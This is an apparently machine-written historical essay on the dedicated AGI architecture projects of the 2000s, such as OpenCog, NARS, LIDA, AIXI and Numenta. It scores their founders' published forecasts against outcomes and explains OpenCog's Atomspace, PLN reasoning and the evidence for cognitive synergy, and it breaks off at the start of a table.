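# The dedicated AGI architecture projects of the 2000s and what became of them

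## What the dedicated AGI projects were and what they set out to do

In the 2000s a few small groups of researchers set out explicitly to build a machine with general intelligence, meaning one that could learn and perform roughly the whole range of intellectual tasks that people can. Researchers now call this aim artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Each group worked from its own design for a whole mind or from a mathematical definition of intelligence. The best-known of these dedicated AGI projects are OpenCog, NARS, LIDA, the work on an ideal agent named AIXI, and the work of a few companies, such as Numenta and Vicarious, that based their designs on the brain.

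The strongest AI systems of 2026 came from deep learning rather than from these projects. Deep learning trains many-layered neural networks by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's numerical weights in many small steps, each meant to reduce its error.

### The complaint about narrow AI

AI research began in the 1950s with the goal of building a thinking machine, and some early programs pursued that goal directly. The General Problem Solver split a goal into subgoals until simple rules of thumb could handle the pieces. It solved the Towers of Hanoi and puzzles in which letters stand for digits, but it learned nothing from solving them. Pei Wang writes in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction to the field (2007, last revised February 2026), that the mainstream moved to special-purpose solutions for particular domains in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because the original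 problem had turned out to be so hard. Wang writes as a participant in the field, having designed NARS.

In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel used the term "narrow AI" for programs that each do one thing, such as play chess, diagnose illness, drive a car or prove theorems. They granted that some of these programs were extremely successful, but disputed the assumption that solving enough subproblems would eventually produce a mind. They argued that the best way to build one aspect of a mind in isolation is often very different from the best way to build it inside an integrated system. If they were right, decades of good work on separate parts could leave the field with parts that do not fit together.

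They also thought that AI researchers had drawn the wrong lessons from the field's failures. Japan's Fifth Generation project had tried to integrate the pieces of AI and failed. Pennachin and Goertzel blamed its lack of any underlying theory of mind, and complained that other researchers had concluded they shouldn't attempt integration at all. Cyc, which Doug Lenat began in the mid-1980s, employed a large staff to type common-sense knowledge into a computer in the language of formal logic. In their view, that kind of knowledge was only a small part of what a mind needs.

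One could reply that turning to tractable problems was a sensible response to the failure of several ambitious projects. Pennachin and Goertzel lent this view some support by conceding that none of the approaches in their own book had been "terribly successful yet" and that some existed only as designs.

People inside the field also made this complaint. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, declared the field "brain-dead since the 70s", and J. Storrs Hall noted in *Foresight with peripheral vision* that the leading AI conference then invited Minsky to give a keynote. Wang dates the renewed calls for general-purpose systems to roughly 2004 to 2007 and says they came from both inside and outside the mainstream. He made one himself in *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2006 symposium paper in which he urged the field to study systems that adapt to their environment and can work with insufficient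 knowledge and resources.

### A name, a workshop and a conference

In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Pennachin were editing a book with the working title "Real AI", which he knew would cause trouble. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel did not love the phrase, but the futurist Ray Kurzweil's term "strong AI" had two drawbacks. It implied that all other AI systems were weak, which seemed wrong for the chess computer Deep Blue, and the philosopher John Searle had already given it a different meaning. TechRadar's 2024 interview with Goertzel, *‘Well the end of aging and death wouldn’t be bad’*, credits "artificial general intelligence" to a group that also included Peter Voss, who was building his own AGI system, whereas Goertzel's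 first-hand account credits only Legg.

Neither of them was the first to use the term. A few years later, someone pointed Goertzel to Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about arms races. Gubrud used the term for machines at least as complex and fast as a human brain that could acquire general knowledge, reason with it, and replace a human mind in almost any industrial or military job. He had no plan for building such a machine; his concern was autonomous weapons. Goertzel and Pennachin's book *Artificial General Intelligence* put the term into circulation. Goertzel dates its publication to 2005 and Wang to 2006.

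About 40 researchers attended the first meeting under the new name, held on 20 and 21 May 2006 in Bethesda, Maryland. Goertzel and Wang (2007) edited the proceedings, *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence*. According to Wang, the researchers agreed only that intelligence should be studied as a whole, and disagreed about what AGI was and how to achieve it. An annual conference began in 2008 at the University of Memphis, and a journal followed in 2009. As the conference entered its second year, Hall relayed Goertzel's report that he was no longer laughed off the stage at mainstream AI meetings.

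Researchers never settled their disagreement over the goal. Wang and Goertzel's *Introduction* to a later volume on the field's foundations describes intelligence as a general-purpose capability that includes generalising to fundamentally new areas, a definition broad enough for nearly everyone to accept. Wang's survey shows that "general" can still be read in different ways. It can mean able to solve every problem that humans can solve, a reading that he thinks favours today's language models. It can also mean able to solve every computable problem, which suits AIXI. NARS fits a third reading, in which the system can *try* to solve any problem that it can represent, with no promise of success. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) settles for a pragmatic goal and proposes seven scenarios as milestones on the way to it. Some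 of the founders' claims are hard to test because a project can fall far short of human performance and still be on course by its founder's definition.

### Cognitive architectures, and two ways to know about penguins

Many of the projects were cognitive architectures, designs of memories, processes and control that have to support many kinds of thinking. The design stays fixed while the knowledge in it changes. *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2016) estimates that there are around three hundred such architectures and examines 84 of them. Only a few are explicitly aimed at AGI, among them NARS, LIDA and CogPrime, Goertzel's design for OpenCog. Others are built for much narrower tasks, such as inspecting surfaces or generating music.

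Two of the oldest architectures had mainly scientific aims. Soar grew out of Allen Newell's attempt at a unified theory of human cognition, in which thinking consists of solving problems with an assortment of heuristics. ACT-R combines if-then rules with equations for things like how quickly a fact comes to mind, and researchers check its models against how people perform the same tasks. Kotseruba and Tsotsos count both among the architectures that pursue AGI, but Pennachin and Goertzel thought Soar had retreated from that goal into experiments in cognitive science.

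The dispute behind this history is about how much of a mind people should specify by hand, such as whether they should write in even a fact as small as that a penguin is a bird that does not fly.

In explicit design, people specify the form that knowledge takes, the rules of inference, and the modules and how they interact. An engineer might store knowledge as statements about categories and type in three of them: penguins are birds, birds fly, and penguins do not fly. She then writes two rules. One passes properties down from a category to its members, and the other settles conflicts in favour of the narrower category. When a user asks whether Pip the penguin can fly, the program finds "birds fly" through the link from penguin to bird, also finds "penguins do not fly", and applies the second rule to answer no. Anyone can trace how it reached that answer. But its answers depend on what the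 engineer thought to include. If she typed in nothing about broken wings, the program will conclude that an injured sparrow can fly.

A neural network instead learns the answer from data. Engineers choose the network and a training task, such as predicting the next word in a huge collection of text, and gradient descent adjusts the network's weights to improve its predictions. That text mostly describes penguins swimming, waddling and huddling, and many sentences mention that they can't fly. After enough training, the network assigns "no" a much higher probability than "yes" as the continuation of "Can a penguin fly?" It has a learned representation of penguins, an internal encoding acquired from data without anyone writing an entry for penguins or specifying the content. This representation is a pattern of numbers that resembles the patterns for other birds in some respects and differs from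 them in others. The network may well answer correctly about the injured sparrow too, because people write a lot about injured animals. But no single line holds the fact about penguins, and the practical way to find out what the network will answer is usually to ask it.

Real systems combine design and learning. Even in a neural network, people design the layers and the training task. The AGI designers also wanted their systems to learn. Pennachin and Goertzel held that a system could be intelligent only if it could learn, especially on its own and incrementally. NARS takes in new statements and revises old ones, but Wang fixed in advance the form of the statements and the rules for combining them. Cyc, whose staff typed in its knowledge, is the extreme case, and it would be unfair to judge the other projects by it. The projects are better compared by which parts their designers fixed and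 which they left to experience.

Kotseruba and Tsotsos found that systems that manipulate explicit symbols do very well at planning and reasoning, but less well at perception and in changing surroundings. Most architectures that appeared after 2000 were hybrids, which combine symbols with network-like parts.

### Where each project started

OpenCog, NARS and LIDA start from a model of the mind. Their designers asked what a mind has to do (remember, infer, attend, choose) and specified processes for doing it. OpenCog descends from the Novamente AI Engine, in which Goertzel and Pennachin combined methods from several schools of AI. They reported that simply wiring together modules from different schools did not work. The methods needed a common form of knowledge to operate on, and the team had to reinvent most of the borrowed ideas to make them fit. Wang instead designed NARS to do everything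 with a single logic of uncertain statements. LIDA, from Stan Franklin's group at the University of Memphis, implements global workspace theory, a psychological theory in which specialised processes compete and the winner's content goes out to all the others.

Marcus Hutter defined AIXI, a theoretical agent, by combining two existing theories. Sequential decision theory specifies how an agent should act when it knows the probabilities that govern its surroundings, and Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction supplies probabilities for an agent that does not know them. Hutter argues that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. It is uncomputable, so a working program can only approximate it.

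Numenta and Vicarious, a later start-up, both based their designs on the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. On 24 March 2005, newspapers across the United States reported that Jeff Hawkins, the inventor of the PalmPilot handheld computer, had a new company, Numenta, that would use neuroscience to reach human-level AI. Its theory, Hierarchical Temporal Memory, treats the neocortex as a memory system that has structure at birth but virtually no knowledge, so Numenta designed the structure by hand and had the system learn the content.

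Wang classifies the projects differently, by the aspect of human intelligence each tries to reproduce. He groups NARS with AIXI because both rest on a general principle of rationality. That grouping is reasonable philosophically, but the two have little in common as engineering, since NARS is designed for conditions where knowledge and computing time are always insufficient and AIXI is defined for unlimited computation.

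### The frontier

The frontier means the most capable general AI systems at a given date. In late 2026 these are large language models, including OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. All of them are trained neural networks whose knowledge of the world consists of learned representations. Wang's survey lists ChatGPT among the representative AGI projects, and its entry stands for all language models because Wang considers them similar enough at that level of description. The entry quotes OpenAI's description of GPT-4, now an old model, as a milestone in "scaling up deep learning". Wang does not accept that language models are the only way to reach AGI, and he objects that the public now treats the two terms as synonyms.

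Few people in the AGI community predicted the rise of deep learning, though some allowed for it. When Pennachin and Goertzel surveyed the field, they remarked that neural networks had inspired fewer direct attempts at general intelligence than symbolic AI had. They rated their own design's chances as excellent, but also allowed that AGI might arrive within ten years by methods "totally unrelated" to any in their book. In 2016, Kotseruba and Tsotsos still left deep learning out of their review because they thought it mainly solved practical problems and offered no unified framework, though they expected it to play some role in future architectures.

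Explaining why the dedicated projects fell behind is harder than showing that they did, and no single kind of evidence is enough. Dated forecasts show how far the founders' expectations missed, but not whether the design was wrong or the work was slow or underfunded. Project histories and company records help with money, staff and changes of plan, though much of that record comes from the founders. Theorems about AIXI are certain, but they concern an agent that nobody can run. Experiments with approximations show which of its properties survive in practice. Comparisons of designed and learned systems address the dispute most directly, provided that both had the same task and similar resources. Ablations, in which researchers remove one component of a system and measure what it loses, can test whether a hand-designed memory or planner still contributes anything once a trained network handles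 most of the task.

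## What the founders forecast and what happened

Several founders of the dedicated projects published dates by which they expected human-level AI, and most of those dates have passed. These forecasts are better evidence of what the founders expected than later recollections, because the founders made them before anyone knew the outcome. Some are hard to score because the forecaster attached a condition or never said exactly what was supposed to happen.

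### Goertzel's dates

Ben Goertzel, who led OpenCog, published more forecast dates than anyone else. In 2006 he gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity". Futurists use "singularity" for the point at which self-improving machines far surpass human abilities. His ten-year forecast was conditional from the start: "if we really, really try". Futurismic's *The AI Manhattan Project*, a blog post of April 2007, relays his claim that general AI could arrive in under a decade with an effort like the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. The blogger remarked that Goertzel ran an AI company and probably had an interest in saying so.

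In 2009 Goertzel told the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, that he had seven years left. The New Atlantis (2009) covered the talk with some mockery, mentioned the old caveat, and reported that Goertzel ended by saying the work needed money and C++ programmers.

In a 2011 roadmap, the OpenCog team forecast a virtual agent with a toddler's abilities in 2011–12, an artificial scientist in 2017–18, "Full-On Human Level AGI" in 2019–21, and a system that improves itself in 2021–23. One of the developers conceded in an online discussion that the timing depended on funding, and guessed that with enough money the work was unlikely to take more than twenty years.

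In 2015 Goertzel hoped for a convincing demonstration by 2020, and he later moved it to 2025. The World Economic Forum (2018) published his views and those of other researchers. He thought that the core algorithms already existed, that people needed to connect them differently, and that human-level AI was less than ten years away. Hava Siegelmann, a programme manager at the American defence research agency DARPA, disagreed that the technology was close. Marek Rosa, who ran the company GoodAI, would not give a number of years but was confident that general AI could happen any day.

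After ChatGPT, Goertzel shortened his forecasts for AGI. In 2024 he gave TechRadar a forecast of three to five years. In a conference talk reported in Futurism's *Matter of Time*, he said three to eight years, but admitted that nobody had solid knowledge of the date. *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*, his May 2026 appeal for staff, partners and investors for a new organisation, says human-level AGI might emerge in 12 to 18 months but could easily take 36 to 48. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a recorded debate from the same year, he gave Shapira a slightly more cautious forecast of 2029, with 2027 and 2032 both possible.

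Over twenty years, Goertzel's target date moved back by about thirteen years, from 2016 to 2029, so the time remaining shrank from ten years to three. But his recent optimism is partly due to other people's systems. His May 2026 post lists Anthropic's model Mythos alongside his own team's work among the signs of how fast the field was moving.

### Other forecasts from the same period

Peter Voss attached no conditions to his forecast. Voss (2006) was convinced that AGI would arrive in less than ten years, and reported that his own company projected three to six. He also maintained that AGI required no new fundamental technology. He expected a system to become much more capable within months once it was ready to learn for itself.

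In 2014, Jeff Hawkins of Numenta said, "We're going to finish this off in less than five years, I believe." He had been talking about the principles of the neocortex and how much biologists still had to learn, so he may have meant only a theory of the cortex. 33rd Square's *Jeff Hawkins Makes A Bold AI Claim* (2014) and Gospel Herald's *Palm Computing and Numenta Founder Jeff Hawkins Says True Machine Intelligence Now Less Than Five Years Away* took him to mean computers that think and reason. At the end of 2019, researchers had neither a thinking computer nor a generally accepted theory of the cortex.

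Pei Wang's *From NARS to a Thinking Machine* proposes to extend the formal model of NARS one stage at a time and, once it is finished, to augment it in several directions. The paper's abstract gives no year for any of these steps, so the plan gives outsiders no way to tell whether the project is late.

Shane Legg, who had suggested the field's name, expected the missing piece to come from machine learning. His year-end blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009) gave 2025 as the most likely year for roughly human-level AGI. His average estimate was 2028 because he also gave some weight to the 2030s, and he was 90% confident that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036.

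Legg's reasoning started with hardware. He expected the fastest supercomputers to reach about 10^18 operations per second by 2020, so that computing power would stop being the main obstacle. The American machine Frontier passed that mark in 2022. He argued that neuroscientists already had a good idea of how the brain learns from reward, but he thought the cortex was the hard part and doubted they would explain it soon enough to help. He guessed instead that within ten years machine learning would produce hierarchical generative models able to "fill the role of cortex within an AGI". Such models learn patterns at several levels of abstraction and can produce new examples of them.

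This forecast was close to what happened. By the end of 2019 researchers had large language models that wrote fluent text. But those models used the transformer, a design from 2017, and none of the techniques Legg had listed, such as deep belief networks and slow feature analysis. It is also hard to check whether a language model does the job of a cortex, because there is no agreed AGI to put it in.

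In the comments, Carl Shulman asked how Legg could be 90% sure of an 18-year window when other people with similar knowledge disagreed. He named Josh Tenenbaum, an MIT expert in both AI and neuroscience. Legg replied that the few people he knew who followed both theoretical neuroscience and AGI had similar estimates, and admitted that this was "quite likely a selection bias".

As of October 2026, the forecasts stand as follows.

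| Date | Who | Claim | Condition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2006 | Voss | AGI in "less than ten years"; three to six at his own company | None | Missed both |
| 2006 | Goertzel | "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity" | "If we really, really try" | Did not happen; nobody made the effort |
| 2009 | Goertzel | Seven years left | The same | The same |
| End of 2009 | Legg | Learned models fill the role of cortex within ten years | None | Right general approach, wrong techniques |
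| End of 2009 | Legg | AGI most likely in 2025; 90% range 2018–2036 | None | Open; no agreement that AGI arrived by 2025 |
| 2011 | OpenCog team | Toddler-level virtual agent, 2011–12 | Funding, according to a developer | Missed |
| 2011 | OpenCog team | Artificial scientist, 2017–18 | The same | Missed |
| 2011 | OpenCog team | "Full-On Human Level AGI", 2019–21 | The same | Missed |
| 2011 | OpenCog team | Self-improvement, 2021–23 | The same | Missed |
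| 2014 | Hawkins | "Finish this off" in less than five years | None | Missed on either reading |
| 2015 | Goertzel | Convincing demonstration by 2020, later 2025 | A hope, not a firm forecast | Missed both |
| 2018 | Goertzel | Human-level AI in less than ten years | None | Open until 2028 |
| 2024 | Goertzel | Three to five years; elsewhere three to eight | None | Open |
| May 2026 | Goertzel | 12 to 18 months, possibly 36 to 48 | None | Open; earliest date May 2027 |
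| 2026 | Goertzel | 2029, possibly 2027 or 2032 | None | Open |
| Undated | Wang | Stages in order, no year in the abstract | None | Nothing to score |

Leaving Legg aside, none of the forecasts whose dates have passed came true. "Convincing demonstration" is a loose phrase, but Goertzel's own account supports counting that forecast as a miss. In May 2026 he said that OpenCog's infrastructure existed in an early form and that the full human-level architecture still had to be built on top of it. The forecasts come from a handful of people, and Goertzel made so many of them that the table has far fewer independent forecasts than rows.

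### Scoring a forecast when nobody met its condition

In 2006 Goertzel forecast that a crash programme would produce human-level AI by 2016. No government or company ran such a programme, so the forecast was never tested. Goertzel said much the same when Shapira brought up the old ten-year claim, replying that the species "certainly didn't" really try, and Shapira conceded the point.

That seems fair, but a cancelled bet earns him no credit either. Goertzel never specified how much money or how many researchers would count as really trying, so a defender can blame any failure on too little effort. He also applied the condition loosely. If the ten years begin only when people start trying, he should still have had ten left in 2009, not seven. He may have been joking about the seven, but a countdown makes sense only if 2016 was a fixed date.

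Goertzel also explained his record to Shapira by saying he had agreed with Ray Kurzweil, who extrapolated the growth of computing power in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* to forecast human-level AI by 2029. If so, he held two consistent forecasts, 2029 at the normal pace and about 2016 with a crash programme. But the first relies on his memory two decades later, and the OpenCog team's forecast of 2019–21 matches neither.

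The roadmap is easier to judge because it had intermediate stages. The team published it in the year the toddler-level agent was due to start taking shape, so they presumably planned that stage around people and money they already had or expected soon. A funding shortfall is therefore a better excuse for missing the 2021 target than the 2012 one. OpenCog had agents in virtual worlds, but none with anything like a toddler's range of abilities. If the team had passed the early stages and stalled at the last one, the miss would look more like ordinary optimism about how long the hard final step would take.

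In a sense, people have since met the 2006 condition. Goertzel thinks the species has really been trying since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and ten years from then is late 2032. But most of the effort goes into language models. If AGI arrives by 2032, Goertzel will have been right that a decade of hard work was enough, but it will still be unknown whether OpenCog could have got there by 2016.

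### What the wider AGI community expected

Goertzel's own colleagues doubted that money would make such a difference. In March 2009 he, Seth Baum and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, the field's second annual conference. Their 2010 paper, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, reports that eleven were in academia, including six doctoral students, and that most of the rest worked at research organisations or technology companies. All but four of the 21 were actively doing AI research. The three researchers asked respondents when AI would pass a Turing test by conversing well enough to seem human, solve problems as well as a third-grader, do Nobel-quality science, and surpass human intelligence. Respondents gave dates for several levels of confidence, with and without massive extra funding.

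AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* gives median estimates of a 10% chance that AI would pass the Turing test by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Respondents changed their dates by only a few years when they imagined an extra $100 billion (some questionnaires said $1 billion by mistake), so the typical respondent can't have believed that trying hard would bring success by 2016.

Several respondents thought a large influx of money would even slow the work down, because researchers would turn to fundraising and administration. Others thought AGI depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable people, or feared that the money would all go to one approach, as it had in Japan's Fifth Generation project. Goertzel and colleagues pointed out that these researchers stood to gain from more funding, so their doubts were probably sincere, but the respondents had no experience of a field with $100 billion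 to spend.

The sample was small, and AI Impacts warns that people who attend such a conference are probably more optimistic than other AI researchers. A 2006 poll of academics at AI@50, a meeting for the field's fiftieth anniversary, suggests how large the difference was. In that poll, 41% said computers would take more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would. Simulating all of human intelligence is harder than passing the Turing test, which accounts for some of the gap. Two years after AGI-09, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines*, nearly half of 60 respondents at the same conference series expected AGI before 2030. The founders were more optimistic still, as one would expect, since someone who expects AGI in 2100 is unlikely to start a project to build it.

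The survey's forecasts also depend heavily on how the tests are worded. Some respondents asked which Turing test the interviewers meant, and the interviewers steered them towards an hour-long version because a chatbot might use tricks to pass a five-minute one. Language models have since passed five-minute versions in experiments, well before the median forecast of 2040. One respondent saw a similar problem with the school test, suggesting that progress in language processing might let a program pass a third-grade exam without being as intelligent as a third-grader.

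### The date and the route

A forecast can be wrong about when AGI will arrive, how people will build it, or both. Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 was almost entirely about timing, since he extrapolated computing power and assumed the software would catch up.

*How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports that most respondents favoured integrating many approaches over relying on any single technique. Among the specific techniques, probability theory had the most supporters and neural networks had only a few. So far, the typical respondent's date looks more sensible than the founders', but their preference for integration looks doubtful, since a single technique, deep learning, has produced the frontier models. Defenders of integration can answer that companies now surround those models with other software. Goertzel makes this argument about Claude Code, Anthropic's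 programming tool. He puts its leaked source at 600,000 lines and describes it as full of "neural-symbolic hackery".

Voss and Goertzel also made claims about how AGI would be reached, which can be judged separately from their dates. Voss wrote in 2006 that no fundamental technology remained to be invented. If language models lead to AGI, he was wrong, because the transformer was invented eleven years later. Goertzel claimed in 2018 that the core algorithms already existed. The transformer was a year old by then, so he could turn out to be right, but for a reason he didn't have in mind.

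Goertzel told Shapira that nobody had foreseen how AI reached its present abilities. But Legg foresaw at least part of it, since he expected learned models to supply what neuroscientists couldn't yet explain. Goertzel has since added language models to his own design as a store of knowledge that the main system consults, but he still denies that they can be the centre of the design. In his May 2026 post, he claims that a tenfold increase in training compute now yields only about a twofold improvement on benchmarks, but he gives no source for the figure.

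His open forecasts therefore need separate scores for date and route. He will have been right about both if a system built around OpenCog's components reaches human level by 2030, but only about the date if a large laboratory gets there first by scaling up a language model.

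## OpenCog: many methods working on one store of knowledge

Ben Goertzel designed OpenCog as he did because he believed that no single method would produce a mind. The system has separate programs for reasoning, learning, vision and language, which all read from and write to one shared store of knowledge. Goertzel hoped they would help each other. For example, when the reasoning program ran out of useful premises, a learning program might find a new one in the data.

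### The store and the programs around it

The store is the Atomspace, a network of nodes joined by links. A link in an ordinary network joins two nodes, but an Atomspace link can join any number of nodes and can also point to other links. This lets the Atomspace record statements about other statements, such as "Ann believes that cats chase mice". OpenCog's developers call both nodes and links "Atoms". In the original system, every Atom could hold a truth value, which gave the strength of a statement and the amount of evidence for it, and an attention value, which gave the Atom's current importance.

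Probabilistic logic networks, or PLN, do the reasoning. PLN takes statements from the Atomspace, applies an inference rule, calculates a truth value for the conclusion and writes the conclusion back.

MOSES, short for meta-optimizing semantic evolutionary search, learns by evolving small programs. For example, to predict which patients in a table will fall ill, it starts with a trivial program, makes many variants, scores each one against the table and builds the next round from the best. It also simplifies the programs as it goes, so that programs that do the same thing look similar. The result is a short rule that a doctor could read and question.

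Economic attention allocation determines which Atoms should get computing time. It treats short-term importance as a kind of money. Atoms gain it when they are useful, lose some as "rent" while they stay in focus, and pass some along their links. If the system has just used "dog", then "bone" and "bark" become a little more important too.

DeSTIN handled vision. Each of its lowest units received a small patch of an image and learned to sort what appeared there into a few common patterns, and the units above them found patterns among those patterns. Because DeSTIN learned its own features, OpenCog contained a small piece of deep learning early on.

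RelEx handled language using hand-written rules. It started from a grammatical analysis of a sentence and extracted the relations between the words. From "the dog chased the cat", it would identify the dog as the subject of "chased" and the cat as the object, and the other programs could store these relations as links.

### One deduction, step by step

Suppose the Atomspace holds statistics about animals. Of all the animals it covers, 30% are birds and 50% can fly. Among the birds, 90% can fly. At a certain pond, 80% of the animals are birds. PLN can use these figures to estimate what share of the animals at the pond can fly.

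It splits the pond's animals into birds and the rest. The flying birds make up 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of the animals there. For the remaining 20%, PLN needs to know how often an animal that isn't a bird can fly. Flying birds are 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 of all animals, so the other flyers (bats and insects, say) are 0.5 − 0.27 = 0.23 of all animals. They belong to the 70% that aren't birds, which gives a rate of 0.23 / 0.7, or about 0.33. The whole calculation is

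0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.3 × 0.9) / (1 − 0.3) ≈ 0.79.

In general, if A is the pond's animals, B is birds and C is flyers, and s stands for strength, the rule is

s(A→C) = s(A→B) × s(B→C) + (1 − s(A→B)) × (s(C) − s(B) × s(B→C)) / (1 − s(B)).

The rule assumes independence, meaning that birds at the pond are as likely to be able to fly as birds in general, and that the other animals there are as likely to as other animals in general. That is often a reasonable guess when nothing else is known. But if the pond is in a zoo and all its birds are penguins, at most 20% of the animals can fly, and the estimate of 0.79 is far too high. The Atomspace may well contain the fact needed to correct the estimate, but PLN has to find it first.

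The inputs also have to be consistent. Suppose another source had estimated that birds make up 60% of all animals. Flying birds alone would then be 54% of all animals, more than the 50% that can supposedly fly, and the formula would give the other animals a −10% chance of flying. Any store that collects estimates from many sources will contain inconsistencies like this, so a reasoning program has to check for them.

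A bigger difficulty is deciding what to infer next. Every conclusion PLN writes back can serve as a premise for further conclusions. If each statement can combine with ten others, there are about ten billion possible chains of ten steps, and nearly all of them lead to something true but useless. A faster computer lets PLN search exhaustively only a few steps further. PLN therefore needs some way of choosing promising premises, and OpenCog used attention allocation for this.

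### Cognitive synergy, and whether anyone measured it

Goertzel calls the help that the methods give each other "cognitive synergy". When one method gets stuck, the system is meant to translate the problem into a form that another method can work on. For instance, PLN might be unable to prove that a patient is at risk of a disease because it lacks a general rule linking symptoms to that disease. MOSES could look for such a rule in the patient data and write it into the Atomspace, where PLN could use it as a premise.

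Goertzel later tried to define this mathematically in *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017). According to his summary in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), the model defines what it means for a process to be stuck and expresses synergy as an inequality. Roughly, translating a problem for another method, solving it there and translating the answer back should take fewer resources than continuing with the first method.

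Researchers could test for this synergy by giving each method the same task and the same computing time, first alone and then in combination, and checking whether the combination solved problems that the separate methods couldn't, or solved them with much less computation. They would also need to try replacing one of the combined methods with something simple, such as a basic rule for choosing premises, because almost any sensible guide will beat blind search. The tasks would have to get harder too, since synergy is supposed to matter most when the number of possible inferences grows very rapidly.

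Members of the project ran at least two experiments of roughly this kind, both on PLN and attention allocation. In 2014, Harrigan, Goertzel and colleagues tried the combination on two standard test problems for Markov logic networks, another way of combining logic with probability (*Guiding Probabilistic Logical Inference with Nonlinear Dynamical Attention Allocation*). PLN handled the problems adequately, but the preliminary results suggested that attention allocation offered "little added value". Textbook problems tend to contain little irrelevant information for an attention mechanism to ignore, so this result isn't strong evidence against synergy.

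Two years later, Goertzel, Belachew and colleagues (2016) got a positive result in *Controlling combinatorial explosion in inference via synergy with nonlinear-dynamical attention allocation*. They had PLN choose premises by their importance. When PLN reached a surprising conclusion, the system raised that conclusion's importance, some of which then spread to related Atoms and made PLN more likely to use them next. They reported that this feedback showed synergy in practice, though in what they called "a very simple logical inference problem".

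The evidence consists of one discouraging result and one encouraging one, both from people working on OpenCog and both about the same two methods. There seems to be no published experiment comparing the full set of methods with the same methods working separately, which is a serious gap because synergy was the main reason to build OpenCog as one system. The hypothesis may still be true, but it was largely untested after more than a decade of work.

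### From Webmind to a virtual dog

OpenCog was Goertzel's third large attempt at this kind of system. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) traces these attempts back to his experiments in the early 1990s with programs that organised themselves by recognising patterns. He had thought it absurd to type in all the knowledge a mind needs, but he found it very hard to get self-organising programs to do anything useful. He wondered whether they were too small or the whole approach was wrong.

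In the late 1990s Goertzel's company Webmind tried to solve the problem of size by running a large population of software agents across many computers on the internet. Each agent did its own reasoning and learning. The computers of the time couldn't run this design efficiently, so Goertzel reorganised it for his next system, Novamente. Novamente's main loop went through cognitive processes (reasoning, then learning, and so on) rather than through agents, as Webmind's had, and each process worked on a central Atomspace. This suited ordinary computers better, because they keep memory and processing apart.

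The Novamente team included Cassio Pennachin, Andre Senna and Pei Wang. They published research papers and made limited practical use of parts of the system, mainly for language processing and signal analysis. In 2008 they released large parts of the code as OpenCog, and outside programmers began to contribute. Linas Vepstas wrote the pattern matcher, which began as a tool for searching the Atomspace and gradually became a programming system.

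OpenCog's maintainers say it was used for a virtual dog that played fetch, work with the robot maker Hanson Robotics, financial systems, genomics, and a project that predicted patients' risk from clinicians' notes. They call several of these "side quests", which seems right. The biomedical projects used real data, but predicting a patient's risk doesn't require a general mind. The virtual dog was closer to the original aim because it had to perceive, choose and act. But it was weak evidence for the design, because a programmer can make a game character fetch a stick without any theory of intelligence.

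Jim Rutt, an outside user, recalls in an interview with Goertzel on The Jim Rutt Show, Rutt's podcast, that he used OpenCog around 2014 to run an artificial deer in a simulated world. The software could in theory use several processors at once, but in practice he had to run several copies of it and write his own software to pass messages between them.

### Learning grammar from text

RelEx depended on a parser called Link Grammar, which treats each word as a jigsaw piece. "Chased", for example, has one connector for a subject on its left and another for an object on its right. A sentence is grammatical if all the pieces fit. People had written the dictionary of pieces by hand, and OpenCog's developers wanted a program that could learn it from text. In an early project blog post collected by Open Hub, a directory of open-source software, one developer describes writing a new Link Grammar parser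 to combine parsing with machine learning.

The basic method counts how often pairs of words occur together, then computes each pair's mutual information, which measures how far the count exceeds what chance would produce. Suppose two words each turn up in one pair out of a thousand. By chance they would form a pair about once in a million. If they pair up twenty times as often, their mutual information is log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. The program links the highest-scoring pairs of words in each sentence, treats those links as the words' connectors, and groups words with similar connectors into classes. In principle it could find classes such as nouns and verbs without having them defined in advance.

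Parsing a sentence can require knowing what its words mean. Matt Mahoney, a programmer known for his work on data compression and a regular on the AGI mailing list, gave the example of eating pizza with pepperoni, with a fork or with Bob. The three sentences look nearly the same, but "with pepperoni" describes the pizza, while "with a fork" and "with Bob" describe the eating. Word counts can supply some of this knowledge, since pepperoni often appears near pizza, but they won't help much with a name that is new to the program.

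Another critic on the list argued in 2024 that the goal itself was the mistake. He said OpenCog's developers had spent about a decade trying to extract a formal grammar, while the people who built language models just trained them to predict words. The developers had a sensible reason to want a grammar, since people could have inspected it and other OpenCog programs could have used it directly. But language models now routinely handle sentences like Mahoney's without being given an explicit grammar or having to produce one. The maintainers still listed the grammar-learning code as active research in 2025.

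### Mahoney's verdict and Goertzel's reply

On 31 January 2019 Mahoney posted an assessment of OpenCog to the mailing list. In its 2011 roadmap, the team had placed human-level AGI in a period beginning that year. Mahoney went through the main components and concluded that they had never become the integrated system the team had planned. Vepstas, by then the lead developer, replied that it was a "very nice post" and that the two of them seemed to be "on the same wavelength". The post covered much more than OpenCog, including the limits of computer hardware, so Vepstas wasn't necessarily agreeing with every line about his project, but he didn't seem to consider the criticism unfair.

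The maintainers' later list shows which components they still supported.

| Component | Mahoney's view in 2019 | Maintainers' list, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
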